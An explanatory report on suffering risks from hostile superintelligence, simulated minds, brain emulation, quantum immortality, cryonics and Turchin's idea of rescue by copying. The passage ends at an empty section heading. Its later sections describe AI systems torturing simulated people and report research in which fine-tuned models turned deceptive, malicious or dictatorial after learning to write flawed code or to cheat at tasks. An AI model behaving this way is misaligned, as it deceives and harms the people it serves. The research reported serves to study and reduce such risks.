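# Simulated minds, hostile superintelligence and rescue by copying

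## What suffering risks and simulated minds are

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk that the future will contain severe suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. Simulated minds are minds that run as computations, and they have experiences if computations can have them at all. A hostile superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could cause suffering on this scale by making great numbers of simulated minds suffer and never letting them die. Alexey Turchin, a researcher on life extension and AI risk, argues that a benevolent superintelligence could free those minds by copying them, and could resurrect the dead by the same method. Nobody can build any of this today, and most of the arguments for and against it are philosophical.

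Suppose a computer runs the mind of a woman in extreme pain, and its operator will not let the pain stop. Far away, a second computer with no connection to the first starts 1,000 copies of her next moment of experience. Each copy remembers the pain but no longer feels it. Alexey Turchin, in *Back to the Future*, argues that she should expect, at odds of about 1,000 to one, to find herself free of the pain. An obvious objection is that the first computer is still running and someone inside it is still in pain, so the second has only added 1,000 people who remember being tortured. Whether the second computer saved anyone depends on what makes a later moment of experience hers and whether the number of copies should affect what she expects, and philosophers disagree about both.

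The second machine is also hard to distinguish from the first. Each holds a mind that never agreed to be there, in surroundings that the operator controls completely. They differ in what the operator wants, and the woman can judge that only by what the operator chooses to show her. Turchin grants that almost the same assumptions make both eternal torture by an AI and the rescue possible.

### Suffering risk

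The standard definition comes from Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. An s-risk, for them, is the risk of an outcome in which so many minds suffer severely that the total dwarfs everything people and animals have suffered on Earth up to now. They build on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's way of sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. Bostrom's 2013 chart already had a place for "hellish" severity, one step worse than death, but he put no concrete outcomes there. Sotala and Gloor fill it in:

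| Scope | Endurable | Terminal | Hellish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | A stolen car | Death | Long torture, then death |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Human extinction | A hellscape for everyone |

Sotala and Gloor have only modest evidence that anything belongs in their hellish column. In one survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most respondents rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and confinement to bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor point out that the patients were imagining these conditions and had not necessarily experienced them. They add that some people in countries with legal euthanasia choose to die. But the personal fate in the hellish column still ends in death, and a simulated mind might not be able to die.

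Sotala and Gloor then separate three kinds of bad outcome. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a million of those were in agony, there would be 10^19 sufferers, roughly a hundred million times the number of humans ever born, while the other 99.9999% could be perfectly happy. In a *net suffering outcome*, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber lives filled mostly with happiness at some point in time. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, the same imbalance holds across everybody who will ever live. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept either of the first two outcomes if they led to enough happy lives later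 on, but would never accept the third.

Suffering can meet this definition without a computer or a malicious agent. Turchin uses the term more narrowly, for people tortured by a malevolent AI. He assumes that every possible universe exists. If so, an AI is torturing people somewhere, however rare such AIs are, and its victims include copies of everyone now alive. Preventing this in our world would not stop it elsewhere, so Turchin looks for ways to rescue victims as well as prevent the torture.

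### Simulated minds and their moments

A simulated mind could begin as a copy of a living person's brain, as a reconstruction of a dead person from whatever traces remain, or as something new. This report uses "simulated" more loosely than neuroscientists do. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a *simulation* if it matches a system's outputs, and an *emulation* if it does so by reproducing the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, would most likely invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that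 produced it, and most people who have died left no diary.

The unit in Turchin's scheme is the *observer-moment*, a brief stretch of one mind's experience. A life is a chain of these moments. On the view he relies on, memory links them, so the next moment after this one is any moment that remembers this one as its immediate past. This rule allows a moment to have more than one successor, and a successor can run on a different machine. The woman in the first computer could therefore have 1,001 next moments, one of them painful.

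If a person ran as software, an operator could save the mind's state, restart it after a deletion, run many instances at once, or edit the next moment before it begins. The operator could also run the mind faster than a brain. *Digital Minds: Importance and Key Research Questions*, an overview of the field, repeats a point by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that electronic circuits are so much faster than neurons that a digital mind could live through many lifetimes in a few hours. At a million times normal speed, for example, an 80-year life would take about 42 minutes. It is not settled whether this would multiply the harm. Running a mind faster would add no harm if the badness of pain depends on how long it lasts by an outside clock rather than on how long it feels.

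All of this assumes that the right computation is enough to produce experience. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the best-known argument for this in 1996. He imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that do the same job, while the person goes on thinking and talking as before throughout. If experience required biology, it would have to fade or vanish at some point without changing what the person thought or said, which Chalmers finds implausible. Critics such as Ned Block and Anil Seth dispute the link between experience and functional organization that the argument depends on, and some researchers think that only living tissue can have experiences. No experiment on a half-replaced person could settle the question, because the person would give the same answers either way.

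Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how likely it is that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience, and the median answer was 90%. They warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already take the idea seriously. They also cite a 2020 survey of philosophers of mind in which functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, with about 36% accepting or leaning toward it. Functionalism holds that experience depends on how a system is organized, not on what it is made of.

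If the premise is false, a hostile AI that fills a data centre with simulated people hurts nobody. A benevolent AI also could not rescue anybody by copying them, and the suffering of people who lived and died in biological bodies would be unchanged.

### Brain emulation in 2026

Scientists are a long way from emulating a human brain, and have not yet produced a faithful emulation of a fly's. Zanichelli and colleagues divide brain emulation into three parts: recording what the neurons do, mapping how they connect, and building a working model from both. They count a brain as whole if the model includes at least 90% of its neurons. By that standard, nobody has recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons. The closest attempts cover about 80% of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*.

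Mapping has gone better. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published the wiring of a fruit fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). A complete map of the male fly's central nervous system followed in September, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Januszewski and Jain (2026) describe it in *A connectomics milestone* as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and they say modelling it "remains out of reach".

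The largest human brain sample mapped synapse by synapse is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Images of an entire human brain would fill at least two zettabytes (two billion terabytes). The cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* quotes a 2023 estimate of $7–21 billion for a mouse brain, for human proofreading alone, though AI has since sharply reduced the proofreading needed. The method also destroys the brain, because technicians have to fix it chemically and slice it into sections tens of nanometres thick. Any recording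 of how the neurons behave has to be made beforehand, while the person or animal is alive.

Mapping a brain does not by itself produce a mind, as an episode from March 2026 showed. The company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Its chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful. The brain model has about 140,000 simplified neurons and largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. A handful of its output neurons steer a virtual body, whose separate controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. The Carboncopies Foundation, in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, objected that such a body can make almost any signal look like fly behaviour,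 even the output of a random number generator. The two accounts mostly agree on the facts, which make the video poor evidence that the brain model works as a fly's brain does and no evidence that anything in the computer feels hungry.

After the September map came out, hobbyists connected versions of it to video games, and one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing a virtual fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) answered that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. He explains that the map gives the number of connections between neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of each cell. Modellers guess those values, borrow them from the literature or fit them. His point about missing data is solid, but the data can't support his claim about consciousness, because researchers have no agreed test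 for it.

The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, says human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away". Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem, and they leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their review. Building an emulation would therefore not settle whether it was conscious, or whether it was the person whose brain the scientists had scanned.

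### Forecasts about digital minds

The first computer system to have experiences may not be a copy of anyone. Experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad in February and March 2025 thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience in principle, with a median of 88%, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But they gave machine learning a 50% chance of coming first and brain simulation 15%. Their median probabilities that someone will have created a digital mind, meaning a computer system with subjective experience and roughly human capacity for wellbeing, were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

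They expected the number of digital minds to grow fast after that. Assuming that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040, the median expert thought that digital minds would together match the capacity for wellbeing of a billion humans within five years, and of a trillion within ten. The experts were split on whether those lives would be good or bad on balance, leaning slightly toward good. These figures are uncertain, and the groups surveyed differed widely. The seven professional forecasters in the sample gave a median probability of 15% for digital minds by 2040, while the specialists in AI research and policy gave 50%. Still, if the growth estimates are roughly right, suffering on the scale that Sotala and Gloor describe could happen without brain scanning. Turchin's rescue requires more, because its copies have to match particular people.

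### Where the idea came from

The hope of raising the dead by technical means is older than computers. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's "common task" was to use science to bring back all of its ancestors. He meant bodily resurrection, which he considered a duty children owe their parents.

Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) supplied the opposite figure, a military supercomputer named AM that has wiped out humanity except for five people, whom it has kept alive and tormented for 109 years. Four of them escape by dying, and AM cannot bring them back. In revenge, it turns the survivor into a creature that cannot kill itself. Turchin traces the idea of s-risks to this story, but the machine he worries about, unlike AM, can recreate victims who have died.

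In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that the dead could be resurrected as computer simulations. He claimed that the universe would end by collapsing to a single state, the Omega Point, and that the available computing power would grow without limit on the way there. Intelligent life could then recreate everyone who had ever lived, if necessary by simulating every possible human. Astronomers found a few years later that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which is strong evidence against the collapse that Tipler needed.

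Turchin keeps the idea of running every possible mind but drops the collapse. In posts and papers from 2018 on, he divides the work among many benevolent AIs in different universes, each making its share at random. He first developed this idea for resurrection and then applied it to suffering, and he recommends the blogger Scott Alexander's 2018 essay "The Hour I First Believed" as an introduction. *Back to the Future* opens with a memory of a night fire in which a girl burned to death behind barred windows, and with the question of what anyone could now do about pain like hers. Some people, Turchin writes, fear endless torture so much that they would rather not exist now than face even a small chance of it. He wants to show that s-risks are curable, at least in theory, so that fear of them need not stop work on AI. He estimates that someone in agony, after allowing for doubt about the philosophy,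 could still give the scheme a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working.

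## How endless simulated life could become a trap

People who fear endless torture partly fear that even death would not stop it. In *Cryonics*, the philosopher Daniel Story (2024) calls this kind of predicament a *trap situation*, in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and the person cannot end it. Such traps exist without computers, but they end when the body dies. Story mentions people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease whose depression nothing relieves, and prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death.

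Another of his cases has no such limit. A technology company runs a virtual world in which mental processes go 10,000 times faster than normal. A user whose mind the company has uploaded finds life there unbearably tedious and wants to leave. Nobody wants the user to suffer, but residents are profitable, so the company prevents them from ending their lives. It keeps the world running for 50 years, and the user lives through 500,000 years of tedium.

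### What simulation adds to captivity

A human captive will age and die, but a simulated one lasts as long as someone supplies power and replaces worn-out hardware. The captor can also make her death reversible by keeping backups. If she erased the program that runs her mind, the captor could load yesterday's backup, and she would carry on with no memory of having escaped. To have the ability that Story's second condition describes, she would need control over every saved copy, including copies she didn't know existed. The captor could also start a thousand instances of her, and a rescuer who freed one would leave 999 behind.

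Running at high speed cuts her off from anyone who might help. At 10,000 times normal speed, one day outside lasts about 27 years inside. An inspector who visited the company once a year would, for her, arrive once every 10,000 years.

The body also puts some limits on pain. People faint or go into shock, and enough brain damage ends the ability to feel anything. An operator who could edit a simulated mind might remove those limits, along with the gradual dulling that makes some long-lasting discomforts bearable. The operator could also make pain more intense than any brain can produce if intensity depends on some quantity in the program that can keep rising, but nobody knows how a brain produces the intensity of pain or whether that intensity has a ceiling.

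### Ettinger's way out

Story criticizes an argument for cryonics, the practice of freezing the bodies or brains of people who have legally died, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Hundreds of people are in storage and thousands more have made plans to join them, at a price of $80,000 or more that life insurance usually covers. Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher, made the first serious proposal in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). He argued that a frozen person has nothing to lose. If the science never arrives, she stays dead, as she would have in a grave, and if it does arrive, she may gain an enormously long life. He added that anyone who woke up and disliked the future could end their life or go back into the freezer, so the worst outcome would be no worse than death. Signing up would then be what game theorists call a *weakly dominant* strategy, one that never does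 worse than the alternative and sometimes does better.

Story objects that revived people may not control when their new life ends. Other people have to look after a frozen body, possibly for centuries, and those who wake it may have nothing in common with those who froze it. He takes seriously both the tedious virtual world and a revival by future humans or a superintelligent AI who keep the person alive for agonizing research. People have often harmed others when it was useful to them, and someone from the distant past would be a rare source of information. He is less concerned about a botched revival that caused a few minutes of pain and confusion before a final death, which would be roughly as bad as no revival. He also thinks it safe to ignore the possibility that we live in a simulation whose makers plan to punish cryonics customers with billions of years of agony, because no evidence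 points that way.

This refutes the claim that cryonics carries no risk. Story doesn't need to estimate the odds, because a single serious possibility of ending up worse off than dead means that cryonics is not a dominant strategy. It may still be a good bet. Thau (2020) argues for it in *Cryonics for All?* and includes the necessary condition that extending a life benefits a person if the added part is worth living. It is hard to know how often that would be true, and Story thinks that the kindness of today's cryonics organizations is little evidence of who will be in charge when revival becomes possible.

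Story argues that nobody can know whether a society able to revive the dead would be too decent to torment them, and that even decent operators could trap a resident. They might forbid residents to end their lives, for generally sound paternalistic reasons. The rule would protect people whose despair would pass, and most residents might be better off with it. But a person revived from an earlier century would probably be very different from the average resident, and the rule could keep her in a life that had become permanently unbearable.

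An operator who wanted to make exceptions would have to distinguish permanent misery from temporary misery. Taking time to decide could be cruel because the simulation runs so fast. If a committee took one week to consider a request, a resident of Story's virtual world would wait about 190 years. The operator also could not simply follow instructions that the resident had left before her death. Story argues separately that waking in the far future would probably change what a person wants and values, and he compares her to someone in 400 BCE trying to judge whether life in the present-day United States would suit them. A closed exit is therefore weak evidence that an operator is hostile.

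### Whether refusing cryonics is any protection

In *hostile resurrection*, someone recreates a dead person as a simulated mind in order to harm them. Turchin thinks people cannot prevent this by refusing cryonic preservation, or even by also erasing the messages, recordings and other data from which an AI could reconstruct them. A hostile AI could work from whatever digital traces were left. If there were none, it could fill in an unknown mind with quantum-random data, so that every possible mind would appear in some universe.

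But if that machine works as he describes, it reaches everyone, whether or not they signed up for cryonics or deleted their data, so it has no bearing on either choice. Refusing cryonics would still stop a captor who needed a preserved brain, and erasing data would make a reconstruction less exact.

There are also practical reasons to doubt that a hostile AI would revive frozen people. If it wanted real people to torment, it would already have billions of living ones, and breeding more would probably be easier than developing a way to revive a few hundred bodies. Most catastrophes that wiped out humanity would also destroy the storage tanks. Still, an AI that had taken over the world might have a use for revived humans, such as trading them to other powers. Nobody has good estimates for any of these possibilities.

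Turchin's second argument is that refusal is actively harmful. A benevolent AI would respect a person's wish not to come back, but a hostile AI would not, so refusal eliminates many of the person's good futures and leaves the bad ones. Suppose a woman has a million possible futures. Turchin has used the numbers below for refusal, and those for signing up are invented for comparison.

| Her choice | Futures in which someone revives her | Hostile revivals | Hostile share |
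| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign up | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Refuse | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

Turchin focuses on the last column, where her chance of waking up in the hands of a hostile AI, if she is revived at all, rises from 10% to 70%. His critics focus on the column before it, where the number of hostile revivals falls from 1,000 to 700. In the 9,000 futures where refusal prevents her revival, she remains dead, which they don't consider a harm to her. On these assumptions, refusal can only reduce the number of hostile futures or leave it unchanged.

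One critic tested Turchin's rule on a life that is certain to end after ten more minutes of agony, rated at −5,000 for each unit of time. Extending that life by ten trillion years at −4,999 would slightly improve the average, so someone who cares only about averages should accept the extension, even though it is plainly far worse. The example concerns stretches of one life rather than separate futures, but the mistake would be the same. Averaging only over the times or futures in which a person exists leaves out the relief of those in which she does not exist.

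Turchin replies that counting totals has absurd results of its own. In *Forever and Again* (Turchin, 2018), he imagines two women whose memories are identical except that one remembers her first cup as green and the other as yellow. If both forget the colour, on his view of identity they become one person who exists in two places, and that person's total has doubled. Anyone who wanted to maximize her total should therefore try to forget as much as possible. He adds that if the universe is constantly branching, as some physicists believe, each version of a person becomes a smaller part of reality every second, yet nobody treats this as a loss. Critics answer the second point by adding together all the branches that descend from the present person, and this total does not shrink.

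The forgetting example is a problem for someone who wants as much of herself as possible to exist, but not for someone who wants fewer people to suffer, because the same number are in pain before and after the two women forget their cups. If the aim is to reduce the number who suffer, refusal is harmless at worst. Turchin traces such disagreements to two kinds of preference. Some people care how things go in all existing worlds, like a mother who wants her child looked after in as many of them as possible. Others care only about what they will go on to experience, and he addresses his argument to them.

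Ignoring the futures in which a person is dead can also make a small chance look large. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin supposes that a person has a one in a million chance of living naturally until 2100 and a one in a thousand chance of being successfully revived after freezing. If some version of her is certain to reach 2100, she is a thousand times more likely to get there by revival than by living naturally. Turchin gives the theory that survival is guaranteed about a 50% chance of being true, so he concludes that her chance of revival rises from 0.1% to 50%. The whole increase comes from assuming that she cannot find herself dead, not from any improvement in the condition of her frozen brain. Philosophers of physics had argued about that assumption long before Turchin applied it to cryonics.

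### Endless survival without a captor

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed what others later called the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this view, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. So whatever danger a person faces, she survives it in some branch, however improbable. *Quantum immortality* is the further claim that she should expect to live for ever. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) quotes a biography according to which Everett believed this about himself. The paper also notes that most recent discussions reject the claim, including those by people who accept many worlds.

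None of the arguments in this debate supports suicide. If quantum immortality is false, death is final and a real loss to the person and everyone who loves them. If quantum immortality is true, dying offers no escape from suffering.

Turchin claims that every moment of a person's experience (an "observer-moment") is followed by another somewhere, so no moment is the last. He thinks this requires only a large and varied enough universe and the assumption that a person survives if an exact copy does. The copies could come from quantum branching or from an infinite space that contains exact copies of the person. His 50% credence in the claim mostly reflects that he does not know whether it is true, and he admits that such numbers are arbitrary.

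The philosopher David Lewis saw how bad this kind of immortality might be. The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* traces his interest to a magazine story he read in about 1960, in which a company claims to transport its customers but really duplicates them and destroys the originals. Lewis thought the customers had little to complain about, provided nothing unpleasant happened to the originals first. "One surviving branch is good enough", he wrote in a letter in 2001. In a lecture that year he argued that nobody should expect the experience of being dead, since there is no such experience. A person who might live or die should therefore divide her expectations among only the branches in which she survives.

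But among the branches in which a dying person survives another hour, those in which she barely holds on vastly outnumber those in which she suddenly recovers. If this repeats without end, she should expect to become ever more damaged, always close to death but never dead. Lewis called this a terrifying corollary. He did not expect it to happen, because he tentatively favoured a rival theory in which the other branches do not persist, but he thought believers in many worlds ought to be afraid.

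### Whether the fatal branches count

*Expecting Immortality* (2007), a short commentary on the lecture, points out that if many worlds is true, everyone always survives in some branch and also dies in a great many others. The dispute is over whether a person can spread her expectations over branches in which she has no further experiences.

Papineau (2003), in *Why you don’t want to get in the box with Schrödinger’s cat*, argues that they can. He was replying to a different philosopher, Peter J. Lewis, who had reached a similar conclusion. If a danger is equally likely to kill a person or leave her unharmed, Peter Lewis says she should weigh only what happens to her successors, all of whom are fine. Papineau says she should weigh every outcome by its probability, whether or not she is there to experience it. She should then make the same choices under many worlds as under ordinary physics.

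Papineau considers three reasons for leaving out the fatal branches. The first is that only experiences have value. But people reasonably care about things nobody will experience, such as a secret garden that will outlive them, and if a future with good experiences is valuable, a future without them is worse. The same reasoning would also make death unimportant in a universe with only one branch. The second reason is that her probability of survival is really 100%, because every successor will know that she has survived. He calls this *premature renormalization*, which means rescaling the probabilities of the surviving branches to add up to one before the event has happened. Her survivor will be right to be certain afterwards, but she still faces a 50% risk beforehand. The third reason is that branches exist only where a mind is present to observe them. That would save the argument, but most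 versions of many worlds don't include this claim.

If Papineau is right, the miserable survivors Lewis described still exist, but their branches have almost no weight. A person would then have no more reason to fear becoming one of them than to fear any other extremely unlikely accident. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, agrees and calls the belief that survival is certain a fallacy about how probability works in a theory where everything happens.

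O'Brien (2025), in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, thinks that rejecting quantum immortality is harder than it looks for physicists and philosophers who accept many worlds because it is simple and want to add nothing to the physics. He starts by asking whether a person's survival against enormous odds is evidence for many worlds. By his account, Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, answers no, because many worlds guarantees that someone survives, but not that *I* do. O'Brien objects that a reductionist can't make this distinction. If only one branch has a survivor, "I" can refer only to that survivor, unless each person has some hidden essence beyond body and psychology. He adds that Papineau's argument has the same form as a well-known objection to using a multiverse to explain why the constants of physics permit life. The objection is that many universes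 make it likely that some universe permits life, but no likelier that this one does. Yet several opponents of quantum immortality find such multiverse explanations acceptable.

O'Brien separates two questions about the future. "What will happen?" covers every branch and can be answered with the standard quantum probabilities. "Where will I find myself?" covers only branches that contain a successor. Papineau thinks the first question should guide decisions, but O'Brien sees nothing in the physics that requires this, so a defender of Papineau's view must add a rule about what rational people are allowed to care about. Without such a rule, or a hidden essence, O'Brien thinks there may be no fact of the matter.

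O'Brien then uses a story to support the view that quantum immortality is the more livable attitude. Humanity comes to depend on a new kind of fusion reactor, and decades later physicists discover that the reactors should have destroyed the world many times over. Everyone in the surviving branches has lived through years of apparent safety, and O'Brien thinks they would stop being afraid and come to expect survival. But people get used to many real dangers, and in this story those who might have disagreed are dead. He acknowledges the second problem but does not solve it.

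O'Brien's argument also doesn't support Lewis's corollary, because he limits it to deaths, such as the fusion disaster, that leave no interval between the fork and the person's awareness of her fate. The endless decline Lewis describes consists of injuries and illnesses that a person lives through and knows about. Even if O'Brien is right about instant annihilation, he has not shown that anyone should expect to linger for ever.

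### Whether survival would be torment

Aranyosi (2012), in *Should we fear quantum torment?*, accepts Lewis's decision to leave out the fatal branches but finds the prospect far less frightening than Lewis did. Aranyosi argues that suffering requires consciousness, not just life, so the branching that matters comes before a person loses consciousness, often well before death. She should therefore expect to avoid an accident altogether rather than survive it badly injured. Brain damage also reduces the ability to suffer, and people who emerge from a coma or a vegetative state have amnesia. In the long run, Aranyosi predicts one extremely brief moment of awareness that might hurt, rather than an eternity of pain.

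Turchin objects that many terrible conditions leave the mind clear. Cancer, full-body paralysis and locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person can hardly move or communicate, need not damage the brain in a way that dulls pain. Aranyosi's reassurance also depends on biology. The operator of a simulated mind could repair the damage and restore the memories each time, so neither brain damage nor memory loss would protect the victim.

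Lenart (2019), in *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty*, asks instead whether the miserable survivor would be the same person. He combines Lewis's own view, that a person is a whole stretched out over time, with the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a later person is you only if nobody else continues you more closely. On this combined view, most people's lives don't include the wretched branches, and Lenart concludes that we almost certainly have nothing to worry about. This may comfort someone who is afraid for herself, but the survivor in the wretched branch remembers her life and is in just as much pain whether or not the two are the same person.

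Turchin doubts that natural decline would last very long. As ordinary survival becomes almost impossible, most of the remaining ways to survive are strange, such as waking up in a simulation or being resurrected by a superintelligence. An AI that tortures people forever may be very unlikely, but there are few ways for a human mind to last almost forever, and he thinks this could be one of the more probable ways. He concludes that quantum immortality would increase each person's risk from hostile AI. That conclusion again depends on leaving out the branches in which that person is dead. If those branches count, their risk depends on how likely it is that someone builds such an AI and that it can reach them.

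## Why a superintelligence might make minds suffer

A superintelligence would need a reason to keep people in pain, and most goals it might have don't provide one. In a standard example, an AI that wanted only to make paperclips might kill everyone for raw materials, but it would gain nothing by torturing them, because a simulated mind in agony uses electricity and makes no paperclips. DiGiovanni accepts this objection in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, even though he works on preventing s-risks. He thinks most goals would leave an AI indifferent to suffering, so failing to give it human values would probably not make it want people to suffer.

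The objection is strong, but it depends on an AI's goals being more or less arbitrary. In practice people choose the goals, and they train AIs on human writing, which contains a good deal of cruelty. Indifference also offers limited protection, because an AI that doesn't care whether anyone suffers will cause suffering whenever this helps it achieve its goals.

### Who wants the suffering

Researchers divide s-risks according to whether anyone intends the suffering, a scheme DiGiovanni credits to Tobias Baumann. In an *agential* s-risk, someone causes the suffering deliberately. In an *incidental* one, the suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and a *natural* one involves no agent.

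| Cause | Kind | What the agent wants | Likely victims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruelty | Agential | Suffering itself | Enemies, or anyone at hand |
| Punishment | Agential | Suffering for wrongdoers | Particular people |
| Threats | Agential | A concession | Whoever the target cares about |
| Research simulations | Incidental | Information | Anyone the simulation contains |
| Simulated workers | Incidental | Labour | Minds designed for the job |
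| Life on untouched planets | Natural | No agent is involved | Mostly animals |

Cruelty, punishment and threats require a hostile AI, or a hostile person giving orders to an obedient one. A blackmailer counts as hostile even if it would rather nobody suffered, because it chooses to use pain to get what it wants. An AI that ran painful simulations for research would be dangerous without being hostile, as would the company in Daniel Story's example, which kept a bored user alive for the revenue.

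The table is also relevant to the fear of being recreated after death. Someone who wants revenge on a particular person has a reason to reconstruct that person, but someone who wants workers would probably find it easier to design them from nothing than to recover the dead. A superintelligence could relieve or spread natural suffering, though it would not be the original cause. If it seeded other planets with wildlife and left the animals to starve, their suffering would be incidental.

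### Cruel people with an obedient AI

The simplest way for an AI to become a torturer is for a cruel person to control it. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes such people in terms of four overlapping traits that psychologists call the *Dark Tetrad*: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), narcissism (an inflated sense of one's importance), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and guilt) and sadism (pleasure in other people's pain). Many people have these traits mildly, but Althaus and Baumann are concerned with the few who have them to an extreme degree. They think such people may be overrepresented among leaders because they crave power and are good at getting it.

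Althaus and Baumann's main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, and Hitler had the executions of the men who plotted to kill him filmed. All three dictators eventually died, but Althaus and Baumann ask what would have happened if Hitler or Stalin had possessed an AI that reliably did what he wanted and the means to upload his own mind. He might have ruled forever, with nobody left to restrain him. This would require engineers to succeed in making an AI obey its owner, so DiGiovanni thinks progress in AI alignment (getting AIs to do what people intend) could make this particular risk worse.

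Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that cruel leaders damage the long-term future "fairly weak". Instability and extreme ideologies may explain much of the harm, and historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Even a sadistic ruler might be satisfied with a few thousand victims, which would be monstrous but far short of an s-risk. To reach astronomical numbers, the ruler would have to want ever more victims or instruct an AI to produce as much suffering as it could.

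The safeguard they discuss most is a test for malevolence that a clever person could not cheat. Existing tests are mostly interviews and questionnaires, which a good liar can pass. Former colleagues could give evidence, but a manipulator may have charmed or bribed them. Brain imaging might one day detect pleasure at seeing others in pain. With a reliable test, societies could screen heads of government, the people whose judgments guide the training of powerful AIs, and the first people whose brains anyone emulates. The last group matters because early emulations could be copied many times and become very influential.

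Even a good test would wrongly flag many harmless people. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 candidates are dangerous and that the test is right 95% of the time about both groups. It would flag nine or ten of the dangerous candidates and about 50 of the others, so about five in six of the people flagged would be harmless. Governments could also use the test to discredit opponents. *What is malevolence?* adds that people with malevolent traits can have sincere moral convictions, which makes them harder to recognize.

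Althaus and Baumann also favour stable democracies and checks on power, though many other people already work on those. They would want some selection against extreme malevolence if parents begin using genetic technology to enhance their children, but they warn that a government could use the same methods to breed out rebelliousness.

### Spite without a spiteful owner

An AI could also become cruel by accident. In a near miss, a small error in an otherwise well-designed AI turns it against the people it was meant to protect. Training could also reward spite. Althaus and Baumann point out that psychopathy and sadism may have survived in humans because they were sometimes useful, and that AIs trained by competing with one another might develop similar traits for similar reasons. DiGiovanni adds that a model can pick up vengefulness from human text, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot as an example.

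The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that works on preventing s-risks, has shifted its research toward this problem. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes the Center's main concern as suffering that AIs deliberately cause during conflicts with one another. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) also covers spite, sadism and a taste for punishment outside conflict. In this research, a *persona* is a set of traits that tend to occur together in a model's training text. Training that strengthens one trait can bring out the others.

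The best-known evidence comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained language models on a narrow task, writing code with security flaws without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the models then asserted that AIs should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Some models misbehaved in as many as half of the test cases. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. This suggests that the models were learning about the kind of character who would write such code for an unsuspecting user.

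Later experiments produced the same effect with milder material. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average after training only on unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. Other models that learned to cheat at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, later produced fantasies about dictatorship.

These results weaken the objection about arbitrary goals, because a language model's character is not drawn at random from all possible characters, and some of those it can adopt are malicious. But a model can produce a villain's lines in a test without wanting to torture people, and the models trained on flawed code were inconsistent and sometimes behaved well. The *Model Persona Research Agenda* concedes that no specific path to catastrophe seems particularly likely.

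Researchers have a partial remedy called *inoculation prompting*. During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they remove it afterwards. In one demonstration, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and the added instruction told the model that it always spoke Spanish. The model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English, apparently because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish. But a similar instruction can later bring the trait back. In 2026 Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues mixed in clearly safe examples under ordinary instructions, which reduced this effect to about the level of a model trained on clean data. Only 5% of the data had to be known to be safe, if those examples were repeated until they made up a quarter of the training.

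### Threats that go wrong

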